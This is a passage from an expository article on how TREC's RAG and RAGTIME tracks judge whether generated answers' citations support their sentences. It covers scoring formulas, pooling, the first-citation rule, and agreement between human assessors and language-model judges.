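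Unlike a page on the live web, a cited passage therefore can't change or disappear. But because the pages are cut into overlapping passages, most sentences appear in two neighbouring passages, so two systems can rely on the same sentence and cite different identifiers. The assessor also reads only the cited passage, whereas the raters in the 2023 audit opened the whole page. If the crucial fact is in the paragraph before the passage begins, the citation fails.

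Teams wrote answers in two of the three tasks. In the "augmented generation" task, the organisers gave every team the same ranked list of passages for each topic, so that only the writing differed. In the full RAG task, each team searched the collection with its own system. The third task, ordinary retrieval, required only ranked lists. The TREC RAG Track (2024) published the same rules for both kinds of answer, which could have at most 400 words and had to be split into sentences, each with a list of passage identifiers.

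The 2024 topics were recent queries from Bing's search logs that have no short factual answer, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships". For 2025 the organisers wanted harder topics. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used an automatic process to turn clusters of related queries into requests of two or three sentences. One request is about the impact of sport on society, especially athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports.

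### What the organisers could pool

The organisers had planned from the start to use pooling. *TREC RAG 2024*, a set of planning slides from the TREC RAG Track in 2023, proposed collecting the teams' answers, pooling all the passages cited in them, and having assessors judge those passages for relevance. The assessors would then check whether the sentences in each answer were supported by the passages they cited. The pool would also supply the list of facts that a good answer should contain.

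Even as planned, pooling would reduce the work of judging relevance but not support. Upadhyay and colleagues' example from the sports topic shows why. One passage in the collection covers college scholarships, the racial integration of professional sport and the growing influence of business. It gets the highest relevance grade, 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, because it addresses about four parts of the request. That grade applies to every system that retrieves or cites the passage. But the example also pairs the passage with three sentences from answers, and each pair gets a different support grade.

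| Answer sentence, in short | What the passage offers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Sport affects society in many ways, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business | Passages on scholarships, integration and business | full |
| Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates, but inequality and representation remain concerns | Robinson's entry into baseball and continuing racism in soccer | partial |
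| COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship but also led to solidarity across the sector | Nothing about COVID-19 | none |

If twenty systems cite this passage, the organisers need one relevance judgment and at least twenty support judgments. In the 2024 rules, they still promised to add every cited passage to the relevance pools, as the slides had proposed. For support, they needed a separate judgment for each pair of sentence and passage, and they did not have the resources to judge every pair.

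### How an assessor grades a citation

The assessor reads one answer sentence and one passage that the system cited for it, then chooses one of three grades:

- **Full support:** the passage backs up all of the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the passage backs up some of the information but not the rest.
- **No support:** the passage doesn't back up any part of the sentence.

TREC automatically counted any sentence without a citation as having no support and, unlike the 2023 audit, made no exceptions. In Thakur and colleagues' sample answer on Taylor Swift, the first sentence says only in general terms that her age has influenced her relationships. It has no citation, so it counts as unsupported. So would an uncited closing sentence that only summarises the supported sentences before it.

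The official wording for "no support" also requires the passage to be "completely irrelevant", which confuses support with relevance. The passage in the table above is highly relevant to its topic but does not support the sentence about COVID-19. Upadhyay and colleagues clearly grade such cases as "no support", but an assessor who took the wording literally might choose "partial support" for a passage that is on topic but confirms nothing in the sentence.

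The sentence in the example of full support lists athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, the four subjects the user named in the request. Almost any general text about sport and society would support it, so a system can raise its score by writing vague sentences, just as it can by copying its sources.

### Weighted precision and weighted recall

The track's two measures are based on those of Liu and colleagues, with a simpler treatment of partial support. Let $s(a, p)$ be 1 if passage $p$ fully supports sentence $a$, 0.5 if it partially supports it, and 0 if it doesn't support it. If $J$ is the set of judged pairs of sentence and passage in an answer, and the answer has $n$ sentences, then

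$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{(a,p)\in J} s(a,p) \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(a,p)\in J} s(a,p)$$

The recall formula assumes that each sentence has at most one judged citation, which was true in both years. The organisers illustrate the measures with a three-sentence answer. One passage partially supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third sentence has no citation. The support scores total 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Dividing by the two judged pairs gives a weighted precision of 1.5/2 = 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a weighted recall of 1.5/3 = 0.5.

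The numerators are identical. If $m$ of the $n$ sentences have a citation, the number of judged pairs is also $m$, and

$$\text{weighted recall} = \text{weighted precision} \times \frac{m}{n}$$

The only information that recall adds to precision is therefore the share of sentences with a citation, which a program can count without an assessor. If every sentence has a citation, the two scores are the same. This happened in nearly half of the runs assessors judged in 2024 and in about half of those in 2025.

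The difference matters for the other runs. In 2024, one GPT-4o system ranked fifth out of 45 by precision, with 0.70, but only 23rd by recall, with 0.45, because roughly a third of its sentences had no citation. It is hard to say which rank is fairer, because the track's measures don't distinguish uncited introductory sentences, which readers might not mind, from uncited claims, which they can't check.

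### One citation per sentence

In 2024, a system could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, and the assessors would have had to read a separate passage for each citation. Teams had submitted 146 runs for the two answer-writing tasks. The organisers reduced the work in three ways. They kept only the two runs that each team had given the highest priority in each task, which left 45. They had these runs judged on 36 of the 301 topics listed in the TREC RAG Track's *TREC 2025 RAG Corpus*. The assessors judged only the first citation of each sentence.

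This still came to 10,907 judgments. If every sentence had carried the maximum of 20 citations, judging them all would have taken about 218,000. The organisers' sample answer in the 2024 rules has 26 citations for ten sentences. At that rate, judging every citation would have taken about 28,000 judgments. With only 10,907, the assessors could have covered about 14 topics instead of 36.

Thakur and colleagues chose to judge more topics rather than more citations. This is the traditional choice in retrieval evaluation, and it is reasonable when the goal is to rank systems, because averaging over many topics keeps the rankings stable. But the scores therefore describe only first citations, which can differ considerably from citations in general.

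The second sentence of the sample answer, which is about how often to take a toddler to the potty, recommends about three times a day: first thing in the morning, after meals and before bedtime. It cites four passages. The first recommends the potty in the morning, after eating and before activities such as going to sleep, but doesn't mention three times a day, so it gives only partial support. The third contains the whole recommendation in almost the same words. A reader who checked all four citations would find the sentence fully supported, but under the first-citation rule the sentence gets half credit.

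The citations in that answer follow the order of the search results, so the first one is the passage that ranked highest for the topic as a whole. For 2025, the TREC RAG Track (2025) told teams to sort each sentence's citations from strongest to weakest support. This should put the best passage first more often, but a system's score now depends partly on how well it identifies its best citation.

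Sorting doesn't help if a sentence needs two sources. For the earlier sentence about cycling, page A covers cardiovascular health, page B covers cholesterol and page C covers both. The table shows how an answer containing only that sentence would score in the 2023 audit and at TREC.

| Pages cited, in order | Recall, 2023 audit | Precision, 2023 audit | Both measures, TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
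| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| C and five unrelated pages | 1 | 0.17 | 1 |

A system that cites both A and B gives the reader everything needed to check the sentence, but it gets no more credit than if it had left out B. This penalizes systems that combine facts from several sources, even though combining facts is a large part of what the harder 2025 topics are supposed to test. If the system split the sentence in two and cited one page for each half, it would score 1. The measure therefore also depends on how a system divides its text into sentences.

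The last row shows the opposite problem. Because assessors judged only the first citation, a system can add five useless citations after it without lowering its weighted precision. Thakur and colleagues write that this measure penalises systems for citing too much, which would be true if assessors judged every citation. Precision falls only if the system puts a poor citation first, including on a sentence that would otherwise have none.

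### The scores

Of the 10,907 pairs from 2024, assessors graded 42% as full support, 25% as partial support and 33% as no support. On 14 of the 36 topics, they saw a grade proposed by GPT-4o before choosing their own. The average score of a judged citation is 0.54 with half credit for partial support, and would be 0.42 with none. A support rate quoted from the track is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with an explanation of how partial support was counted.

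On the 22 topics that the assessors judged without any such help, the best run reached 0.79 on both measures with fewer than five sentences per answer. The next best reached 0.78 with more than thirteen. The second system supported almost three times as much text, but this doesn't raise its score on either measure.

One of the lowest scores is probably due to missing data. In Thakur and colleagues' table of human scores, the answers in the run webis-manual averaged 1.7 sentences, and the run's precision was about 0.1. In their table of GPT-4o's scores for the same topics, the run's answers averaged 14.1 sentences and its precision was 0.70. Most likely the assessors received only a small part of this run. Automatic judges tend to be more generous, but that can't explain why the answers were eight times as long. Two other runs, both from one team, show a similar difference in length.

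The organisers had fewer human judgments in 2025. Assessors picked 22 of the 105 topics according to their own preferences. These have human judgments of relevance and of the content of the answers, but only 17 topics have human judgments of support, which cover 55 runs. Upadhyay and colleagues also had GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, grade the first citations on the same 17 topics. The table shows six of the runs.

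| Run | Precision, assessors | Recall, assessors | Recall, GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| bm25-rz7b-2025a | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| gpt41 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| grilllab-gpt45-gen | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| KG-AG-1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The median recall of the 55 runs was 0.41 according to the assessors and 0.56 according to the model, which scored almost every run higher than the assessors did. In 2024, the median from human judgments was 0.45 on the 22 topics judged without GPT-4o's help. The difference between the years doesn't show whether systems got worse at citing, because the 2025 topics were longer and harder, the teams were partly different, and sorting the citations should have raised the scores by an unknown amount.

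Scores varied widely, even though the systems had the same topics and the same passages available. For some systems, the first citation supported most sentences, while for others it hardly ever did. The lowest-scoring run had recall below 0.05. A score that low may come from attaching the wrong identifiers to sentences or from inventing facts, and the measure can't distinguish between them.

A high support score doesn't make an answer useful either. The top run, no-llm-refined, was probably put together without a language model, as its name suggests, and so from text in the sources, like the copying baseline in ALCE. Assessors also checked by hand how much of the essential information 20 of the runs contained. No-llm-refined came last, with 6%. Kun-Third came first, with 39%, but had a support score of only 0.36. Across the 20 runs, the two scores were practically uncorrelated.

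### Adding a new system

Unlike the 2023 audit, the track lets researchers compare old systems with new ones. NIST archives the runs, and the passages stay the same, so one assessor can judge an answer from 2024 and an answer from a new system against the same collection.

But the old support judgments don't cover the new answers. In 2024, a run needed about 240 judgments on average, and a new run on the same 36 topics would need roughly as many. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025) offers that year's support judgments for download. They cover one citation per sentence and up to two runs per team, and are useful mainly for testing automatic judges. NIST's *2025 RAG Search Track* (2025) lists topics, relevance judgments and nuggets, but no support judgments.

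The track continued in 2026. NIST's *Call for Participation* lists the same three tasks, with runs due at the end of July, and allows systems in the full RAG task to answer without retrieval. It mentions no change to how assessors judge support, though NIST had not settled the task details when it issued the call. The conference was scheduled for 16–20 November, and the organisers don't seem to have published any support scores from 2026 yet.

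## The same citations judged twice: how far assessors and models agree on support

The organisers of the 2024 TREC track collected two support grades for each of the 10,907 pairs of sentence and passage, one from a NIST assessor and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares the two sets of grades. GPT-4o received one sentence and one passage at a time, with a prompt that defined the three grades, suggested the "according to the citation" test, and instructed it to give a grade without an explanation. On 22 topics the assessors graded without seeing GPT-4o's grades, and on the other 14 they saw its grade before choosing their own.

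### How often the grades match

The tables show the percentage of pairs that received each combination of grades. This is the result for the 22 topics that the assessors judged from scratch (6,742 pairs):

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: none | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| Assessor: partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Assessor: full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
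| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

And this is the result for the 14 topics on which they saw the model's grade (4,165 pairs, with small rounding errors in the totals):

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: none | 15.9 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 30.7 |
| Assessor: partial | 1.8 | 18.7 | 5.4 | 25.9 |
| Assessor: full | 1.3 | 4.7 | 37.5 | 43.5 |
| Total | 19.0 | 31.9 | 49.2 | 100 |

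The diagonal of each table adds up to the share of identical grades, which is 56% from scratch and 72% with the model's grade in view. For kappa, the agreement expected by chance comes from the totals. For the topics judged from scratch,

$$p_e = 0.347 \times 0.180 + 0.245 \times 0.359 + 0.408 \times 0.461 = 0.339$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.560 - 0.339}{1 - 0.339} = 0.33$$

The same calculation gives 0.57 for the other 14 topics. By the usual convention, 0.33 is only fair agreement. It is well below the 0.56 for the relevance of the Chinese news documents, although that figure comes from two people judging with two grades.

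When the assessors graded from scratch, GPT-4o gave a higher grade than they did for 31% of the pairs and a lower one for 13%. With half credit for partial support, the average citation scores 0.53 based on the assessors' grades and 0.64 based on GPT-4o's. The support rate for the same citations could be 41% (assessors) or 46% (GPT-4o) if only full support counts, and 65% (assessors) or 82% (GPT-4o) if partial support counts too.

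### Did the model's grade sway the assessors?

Agreement was 16 points higher when the assessors could see GPT-4o's grade. They may have leaned towards that grade, an effect called anchoring, or they may have reread the passage after seeing it and found evidence they had missed. But the two conditions used different topics, so the 14 topics judged with the grade visible may have been easier to judge.

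The tables show that GPT-4o used "partial", the grade that causes the most disagreement, a little less often on the 14 topics than on the 22. If the assessors had agreed with each of its grades as often as they did on the 22 topics, this difference would have raised agreement from 56% to 57%. The mix of grades therefore explains very little of the increase, though the 14 topics could have been easier in ways the mix doesn't show.

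When GPT-4o graded support as "partial", assessors working from scratch agreed 33% of the time, and assessors who saw its grade agreed 59% of the time. But flat contradictions, where one judge chose "full" and the other "none", were no rarer when assessors saw the grade. They made up 7.4% of the pairs from scratch and 7.6% with the grade in view. If seeing the grade mainly helped assessors find evidence they had overlooked, the cases where GPT-4o chose "full" and the assessor chose "none" should have declined, but they rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.3%.

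This looks more like anchoring, with assessors going along with the model on borderline cases and overruling it on clear ones. Thakur and colleagues similarly say that assessors tended to agree with GPT-4o unless it had made an obvious mistake. Measuring how many of the 16 points are due to anchoring would take an experiment in which some assessors see GPT-4o's grades and others judge the same pairs without them. Until then, the 72% shouldn't count as evidence that GPT-4o judges well, since the assessors' grades in that condition are not independent of the model's.

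### Why the rankings agree anyway

The two judges agree much more about systems than about citations. Thakur and colleagues computed Kendall's tau over all individual answers, over the systems within each topic (averaged over topics), and over the systems' average scores.

| | From scratch, 22 topics | Grade visible, 14 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Identical grades | 56% | 72% |
| Tau over single answers, precision / recall | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
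| Tau within a topic, precision / recall | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.70 |
| Tau over runs, precision / recall | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.79 / 0.82 |

Much of the difference between the levels is due to averaging. If the grades count as 0, 0.5 and 1, GPT-4o's score for a pair from the 22 topics is on average 0.11 higher than the assessor's, with a standard deviation of 0.39. One answer has about seven judged sentences, so averaging over them reduces the random part of the difference to about 0.39/√7, or 0.15, which is still enough to reorder many answers. A whole run has about 150, which reduces it to 0.03. That is small compared with the range of the runs' scores, from about 0.1 to 0.79. The true figure will be somewhat larger than 0.03, because the errors within a topic are probably correlated.

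Averaging doesn't shrink the constant part of the difference, but if that part is the same for every system, it doesn't affect the ranking, as with the strict and lenient assessors in Voorhees's study.

Tau over runs was lower on the 14 topics, even though the judges agreed on more of the individual grades. With fewer topics, each run had only about 93 judged sentences, so less of the random error cancelled out. This may not be the whole explanation, but the result shows that agreement on individual grades and agreement on rankings can move in opposite directions.

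Recall also has a built-in advantage over precision in this comparison, because it depends partly on the share of sentences that have a citation. That share is the same for both judges, so some of their agreement on recall doesn't come from judging support the same way.

The 2025 track repeated the comparison with GPT-OSS 120B in place of GPT-4o, and Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the model is a reliable substitute for assessors at the level of whole runs. Their published recall scores for 55 runs give a tau of about 0.84, which means the model and the assessors ranked about 8% of the pairs of runs in opposite orders. The very good and very bad runs are easy to tell apart, but among the 28 runs that the assessors ranked 13th to 40th, the model reversed the order of more than a fifth of the pairs.

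GPT-OSS's generosity was also far from uniform, as these three runs show.

| Run | Recall, assessors (rank) | Recall, GPT-OSS 120B (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| nugget-generation | 0.78 (4th) | 0.82 (5th) |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.48 (17th) | 0.79 (6th) |
| rag25_qwen3_20_ag | 0.46 (22nd) | 0.51 (35th) |

More topics would not necessarily fix this, because averaging doesn't remove an error that comes from the way a system writes.

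An error of this kind reversed the result of one recent study. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared a system that searches research papers for passages with one that browses a wiki compiled from the same papers by a language model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether the cited text supported each claim, and at first it found support for 18.9% of the search system's cited claims and 40.2% of the wiki system's. Cochran then discovered that the scoring script cut off cited texts after 1,500 characters. This had shortened the evidence for 128 of the search system's 132 claims but none of the wiki excerpts, which were all within the limit. With the full texts, the search system scored higher, at 53.8% to the wiki system's 41.5%.

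### The 537 disputed pairs

When an assessor and GPT-4o disagree, the tables don't show which is right. To find out, Thakur and colleagues drew 15 disputed pairs from nearly every topic, for a total of 537 pairs. A new human judge graded these from scratch, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B graded them using the same prompt as GPT-4o.

| Judge and condition | Same grade as GPT-4o | Same grade as assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with assessor |
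|---|---|---|---|---|
| New human judge, from scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| New human judge, grade visible | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1, from scratch | not reported | not reported | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1, grade visible | not reported | not reported | 0.46 | −0.06 |

("Grade visible" refers to the original assessors.) Thakur and colleagues were surprised that a person agreed with the model more often than with another person. They took this as a sign that language models "can be a reliable alternative for support assessment", though they add that it also shows how widely opinions differ.

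The kappas in this table are easy to misread because the sample contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed. If the sample has the same mix of disagreements as the full data from the 22 topics, the kappa between GPT-4o and the assessors is about −0.40 in the sample, compared with 0.33 on all the pairs from those topics.

The same selection lowers the kappa of any third judge. A judge who accepted every grade on which GPT-4o and the assessor agree, and tossed a coin to choose between their grades when they differ, would match each of them on 78% of all pairs, with a kappa of about 0.66. On the disputed pairs alone, the kappa would drop to about 0.26 with the assessor and 0.22 with GPT-4o. The new judge graded none of the 56% of pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, so the −0.03 in the table doesn't mean that NIST's assessors grade no better than chance.

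The comparison between 51% and 31% is more useful. Disputed pairs make up 44% of the data from the 22 topics, so across all pairs from those topics, disputed or not, the new judge would agree with GPT-4o about 9 percentage points more often than with the assessors. This person's labels for the undisputed pairs wouldn't change that gap, because GPT-4o and the assessors gave those pairs the same label.

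That could mean that GPT-4o is more accurate, or that the new judge was more lenient than the assessors. GPT-4o had given the higher grade in 70% of the disputes on the 22 topics, so a judge who always picked the higher grade would side with it 70% of the time, whichever grade was right. The new judge did lean toward higher grades, grading half of the disputed pairs as full support, while the assessors had graded 47% of them as no support. One new judge isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

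Llama's high agreement with GPT-4o is also weak confirmation. Both models graded about half of the disputed pairs as partial support, which suggests a shared tendency to choose that grade.

Still, some of the assessors' grades were wrong. One answer about Taylor Swift's relationships said that her romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage said nearly the same thing, but the assessor graded it as no support. Thakur and colleagues found several cases like this, where the assessor had missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. In another case, the assessor graded a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles as fully supported, although the passage didn't support it, possibly because the assessor already knew about the relationship. GPT-4o made different mistakes. It failed to distinguish police from security specialists, and it sometimes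 graded a sentence as fully supported while overlooking the end of the sentence.

### How well do people agree with each other?

The 56% would be easier to interpret if two NIST assessors had independently graded the same random sample of pairs, but neither Thakur and colleagues nor Upadhyay and colleagues report such a test. GPT-4o is as good as another assessor if two assessors would also agree on only about 56% of the pairs, but much worse if they would agree on 80%. The closest evidence is from the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, in which pairs of raters agreed 82% of the time, but those raters judged other systems and could read the whole cited page.

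Two studies from 2026 did measure agreement between people. Cochran had two annotators check a sample of 100 cited claims, 50 from each system. In 94 cases they agreed on whether the cited text supported the claim, with a kappa of 0.81. Given the full texts, GPT-5.4 agreed with one annotator on 69 claims and with the other on 65, for kappas of 0.40 and 0.33. Cochran had decided in advance to trust the model only if it reached 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.40. The model narrowly missed this threshold with one annotator and clearly missed it with the other.

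The other study found much better agreement between people and a model. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and told them to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. A small DeepSeek model, deepseek-v4-flash, then judged whether the quotations supported the claims. Two of the study's authors graded 70 of the same cases without seeing the model's verdicts. Their kappa with each other was 0.85, and their kappas with the model were 0.86 and 0.81.

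Zhang and colleagues chose the 70 cases by the model's grade rather than at random. They took 30 graded as full support, 30 as partial and 10 as neither, although fewer than 2% of all the claims were graded as neither. This does not matter much, because reweighting the cases to the real proportions gives kappas of about 0.88 and 0.85 for agreement with the model.

The high agreement more likely arose because the task was easier. The quotations averaged between about 110 and 210 characters, depending on the model that wrote the answer, compared with 500 to 1,000 for a typical TREC passage, so the annotators had little text in which to overlook something. They were also authors of the study and knew the definitions well, whereas TREC's assessors had one-sentence definitions of the grades. People can evidently agree closely about support when the evidence is short and they share a standard.

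The models erred in different directions in these studies. At TREC, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS graded more generously than the assessors. In Cochran's study, every remaining disagreement was over a claim that the annotators considered supported and GPT-5.4 graded as only partly supported or, in a few cases, contradicted. In Zhang's study too, the annotator gave the higher grade in every disagreement with the model. An evaluator therefore can't use a figure from someone else's study to correct for a model's bias.

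Zhang and colleagues also repeated their evaluation with other models as judges. When xAI's grok-4.3 was the judge, the share of fully supported claims fell for all 14 systems, by between 5 and 20 percentage points. For Google's gemini-3.8-flash, it fell from 73.5% to 53.6%. The two judges' rankings still have a tau of 0.89, nearly the same as at TREC.

### When almost every label is the same

Kappa can also be low because one label is much more common than the others. In an example that doesn't involve citations, Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues (2026), in *SimInter*, used language models to simulate people who want film recommendations, and had annotators check 105 claims about these simulated users against interview transcripts. With the grades reduced to at least partly supported or not, two of the annotators agreed on 93.3% of the claims, but their kappa was only 0.20. The published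 percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts.

| | Annotator B: supported | Annotator B: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: supported | 97 | 1 |
| Annotator A: not supported | 6 | 1 |

A accepted 98 of the claims and B accepted 103. Two people who accepted claims at those rates without reading them would agree 91.7% of the time, so the annotators could beat chance by at most 8.3 percentage points, and they beat it by 1.7. The result depends on very few claims. If A and B had each rejected the same number of claims but had no rejected claim in common, they would still have agreed on 91% of the claims, and kappa would have been −0.03. If they had rejected two of the same claims, kappa would have been 0.43.

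Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1 in such cases, a measure whose correction for chance becomes small when one label dominates. It is 0.89 for Shahabi's three annotators, but this number can be misleading too. A and B agreed well on the many claims that were easy to accept, but they both rejected only one of the eight claims that at least one of them rejected. If an evaluation is meant to find unsupported claims, this sample provides very little evidence about whether A and B can do so.

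High chance agreement does not explain the low kappa at TREC. The assessors' grades there were spread fairly evenly (41% full, 25% partial and 35% none), so chance agreement was only 34%. But high chance agreement will become a bigger problem as systems get better at citing. In Zhang's study, the quotations gave at least partial support to over 98% of the claims for most of the models. If an evaluator reduced those grades to "some support" or "none", even careful judges could get a very low kappa, and the evaluator would need to add more unsupported claims to the sample to make kappa informative.

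### What makes partial support hard to judge

Judges agree least on the grade "partial". On the 22 topics that TREC's assessors judged from scratch, both judges chose "partial" for 11.9% of the pairs, and at least one chose it for 48.5%. The overlap, the first figure divided by the second, is 0.25, compared with 0.35 for "none" and 0.54 for "full".

Merging the grades helps less than one might expect. If "partial" and "none" count as one grade, the judges agree on 74% of the pairs, and kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.47. If "partial" and "full" count as one, kappa is only 0.37 and the judges agree on 75% of the pairs, so for one pair in four they disagree about whether the passage supports any part of the sentence.

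The grade of partial support covers very different cases. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model wrote that a patient should be told about taking a low dose of aspirin daily, from the 12th week of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation confirms everything except the week. In an example from Thakur and colleagues, the sentence says that Taylor Swift became less naive and more discerning in her choice of partners as she matured, and the passage quotes someone who says that she is now "way less naive". GPT-4o graded this as partial support, while the assessor graded it as no support. If both examples count as partial support, each citation earns half a point, although the first source lacks only a detail and the second lacks half of the statement.

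Longer sentences are more likely to contain at least one unconfirmed detail. In Zhang's study, quotations chosen by Anthropic's claude-opus-5 fully supported 59% of its claims with fewer than 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. Systems that write long sentences therefore usually receive "partial" grades, and their scores depend on how a judge treats that grade.

Judges also differ in how much they will infer, which Rashkin and colleagues left open in their definition of attribution. Another claim in Zhang's study is that certain statins, at stated doses, can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The quotation lists the same drugs and mentions "high-intensity" reductions, but includes no dose or percentage. Zhang and colleagues grade this as partial support. A cardiologist might well call it full support, because in cardiology "high-intensity" conventionally means a reduction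 of at least 50%.

Differences of this kind can be very large. Shahabi and colleagues had three annotators choose between "supported" and "partially supported", without saying how much evidence the higher grade required. The annotators chose "supported" for 69%, 42% and 25% of the same claims. The strictest one seems to have wanted nearly the same words in the transcript, while the other two accepted a paraphrase. On average across pairs of annotators, one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported" for 32% of the claims.

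At the lower end of the scale, judges have to distinguish partial support from a passage that is merely on the same subject. According to Thakur and colleagues, one of GPT-4o's typical errors was choosing "partial" when the passage had a similar theme but confirmed nothing in the sentence. The wording of the grades doesn't explain why it did this more often than the assessors did. If anything, the phrase "completely irrelevant" in TREC's definition of "no support" should have made the assessors more likely to choose "partial". GPT-4o's prompt didn't include that phrase, but the model chose "partial" for 36% of the pairs, compared with 25% for the assessors.

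Splitting answers into single claims should make the middle grade rarer, since a short claim has fewer parts that can go unconfirmed. This seems to work when people do the judging, as Cochran's annotators put only about 6% of the search system's sampled claims between supported and unsupported. But GPT-5.4, judging all the cited claims from the same answers, rated 31% of the search system's claims and 51% of the wiki system's as partly supported.

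## RAGTIME 2025: pooled documents, nuggets and missing support judgments

In the 2025 RAG track, the run with the best support score contained only 6% of the essential information. RAGTIME ("RAG TREC Instrument for Multilingual Evaluation"), a new TREC track that year, scored support and content together by giving a system credit for a piece of information only if the citations supported the sentence that contained it. Assessors judged only about two thirds of the citations, so the track also became an unplanned test of the effects of incomplete judgments.

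### Where nuggets come from

A nugget is one piece of information that a good answer should contain. In *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, Dietz, Li and colleagues trace the use of nuggets in evaluation to TREC's 2003 question answering track. Some questions in that track asked who a person was or what a thing was. No single phrase could be the right answer, so assessors listed the facts a good answer would include and checked which ones each system had found.

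Researchers who study automatic summaries arrived at a similar method in 2004. They collected several human summaries of the same events, looked for recurring statements, and weighted each by the number of summaries that contained it. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example with four summaries. The statement that two Libyans were accused of the Lockerbie bombing appears in all four, so it has a weight of 4. The date of the indictment, 1991, appears in three, so it has a weight of 3.

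Neither method deals with citations. A false statement also affects the score in the same way as a true one that nobody listed, since neither statement matches a nugget. Mayfield and colleagues designed the ARGUE (Automated Report Generation Under Evaluation) framework to fix both problems. In ARGUE, a nugget is a question with a list of acceptable answers, each paired with the documents that confirm it.

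In their example, a Hollywood reporter wants to know when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each held the record as the highest-grossing film, and what the studios did to bring people back to the cinema. One of the five nuggets is the question of when *Endgame* took the record. The answer "2019" is acceptable with a citation to any of seven documents, but "July 20, 2019" is acceptable only with document D3 and "July 21, 2019" only with D13, apparently because of a difference in time zones. A report that gives July 20 and cites D13 therefore earns no credit for that answer, even though the date would be acceptable with D3.

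Mayfield and colleagues regard nuggets as opinions, just as retrieval researchers regard relevance judgments. The assessor decides what is essential for this reader, and another assessor would choose somewhat differently. The researchers therefore don't want to penalise a system for a well-cited sentence that matches no nugget. They also want people to write the nuggets, because if a language model wrote them, a system could score well just by matching that model's choices.

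### How ARGUE scores a report

An assessor or a program answers up to eight yes/no questions about each sentence. The main outcomes are these:

- **Reward:** the cited document supports the sentence, and the sentence answers a nugget question.
- **Penalty:** the cited document doesn't support the sentence, or the sentence makes a new claim that needs a source and has none.
- **No effect:** the sentence needs no citation, repeats an earlier claim, or has a good citation but answers no nugget question.

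Precision is the number of rewarded sentences divided by the total number of sentences rewarded or penalised. Recall is the share of nuggets that the report answers with proper support.

Mayfield and colleagues score a sample report of 16 sentences for the Hollywood reporter. Five sentences are rewarded, none are penalized, and eleven don't affect the score, so precision is 5/5 = 1.0. Three of the five rewarded sentences answer the same question about the re-release of *Avatar* in China, so the report answers only three of the five nuggets and recall is 3/5 = 0.6.

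Only seven of the 16 sentences have a citation. The RAG track would count the other nine as unsupported, giving a weighted recall of 7/16, or 0.44. ARGUE's precision is perfect only because all nine are excused, which is somewhat generous. One of them contains the claim that re-releasing the film with extra content was part of Marvel's strategy, which no earlier sentence had mentioned. The citations for this claim come in the next two sentences.

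### From the pool to the score

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers and NIST's assessors turned this framework into an evaluation campaign. Several of the organisers had also run the earlier track on Chinese, Persian and Russian news. The RAGTIME collection has about four million news articles from August 2021 to July 2024, a quarter each in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. The systems write their reports in English, whatever language the sources are in. In one sample request, an archaeologist leading an expedition in South America asks for the theories about how and why the Incas built Machu Picchu.

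A citation points to a whole article, so the crucial fact can't fall just outside the cited text, as it can with the RAG track's passages. But the assessor has more to read, since English articles in the collection average 3,100 characters, several times the length of a typical RAG track passage. The assessor also often has to compare an English sentence with an article in Russian or Chinese.

In the first phase, the organisers built a pool of documents for each problem statement from the first three documents cited for each report sentence and the top three from each run in a separate search task. Assessors graded the documents for their value to the report. They also highlighted useful passages and put the important facts into English so that a colleague who couldn't read the original could use them.

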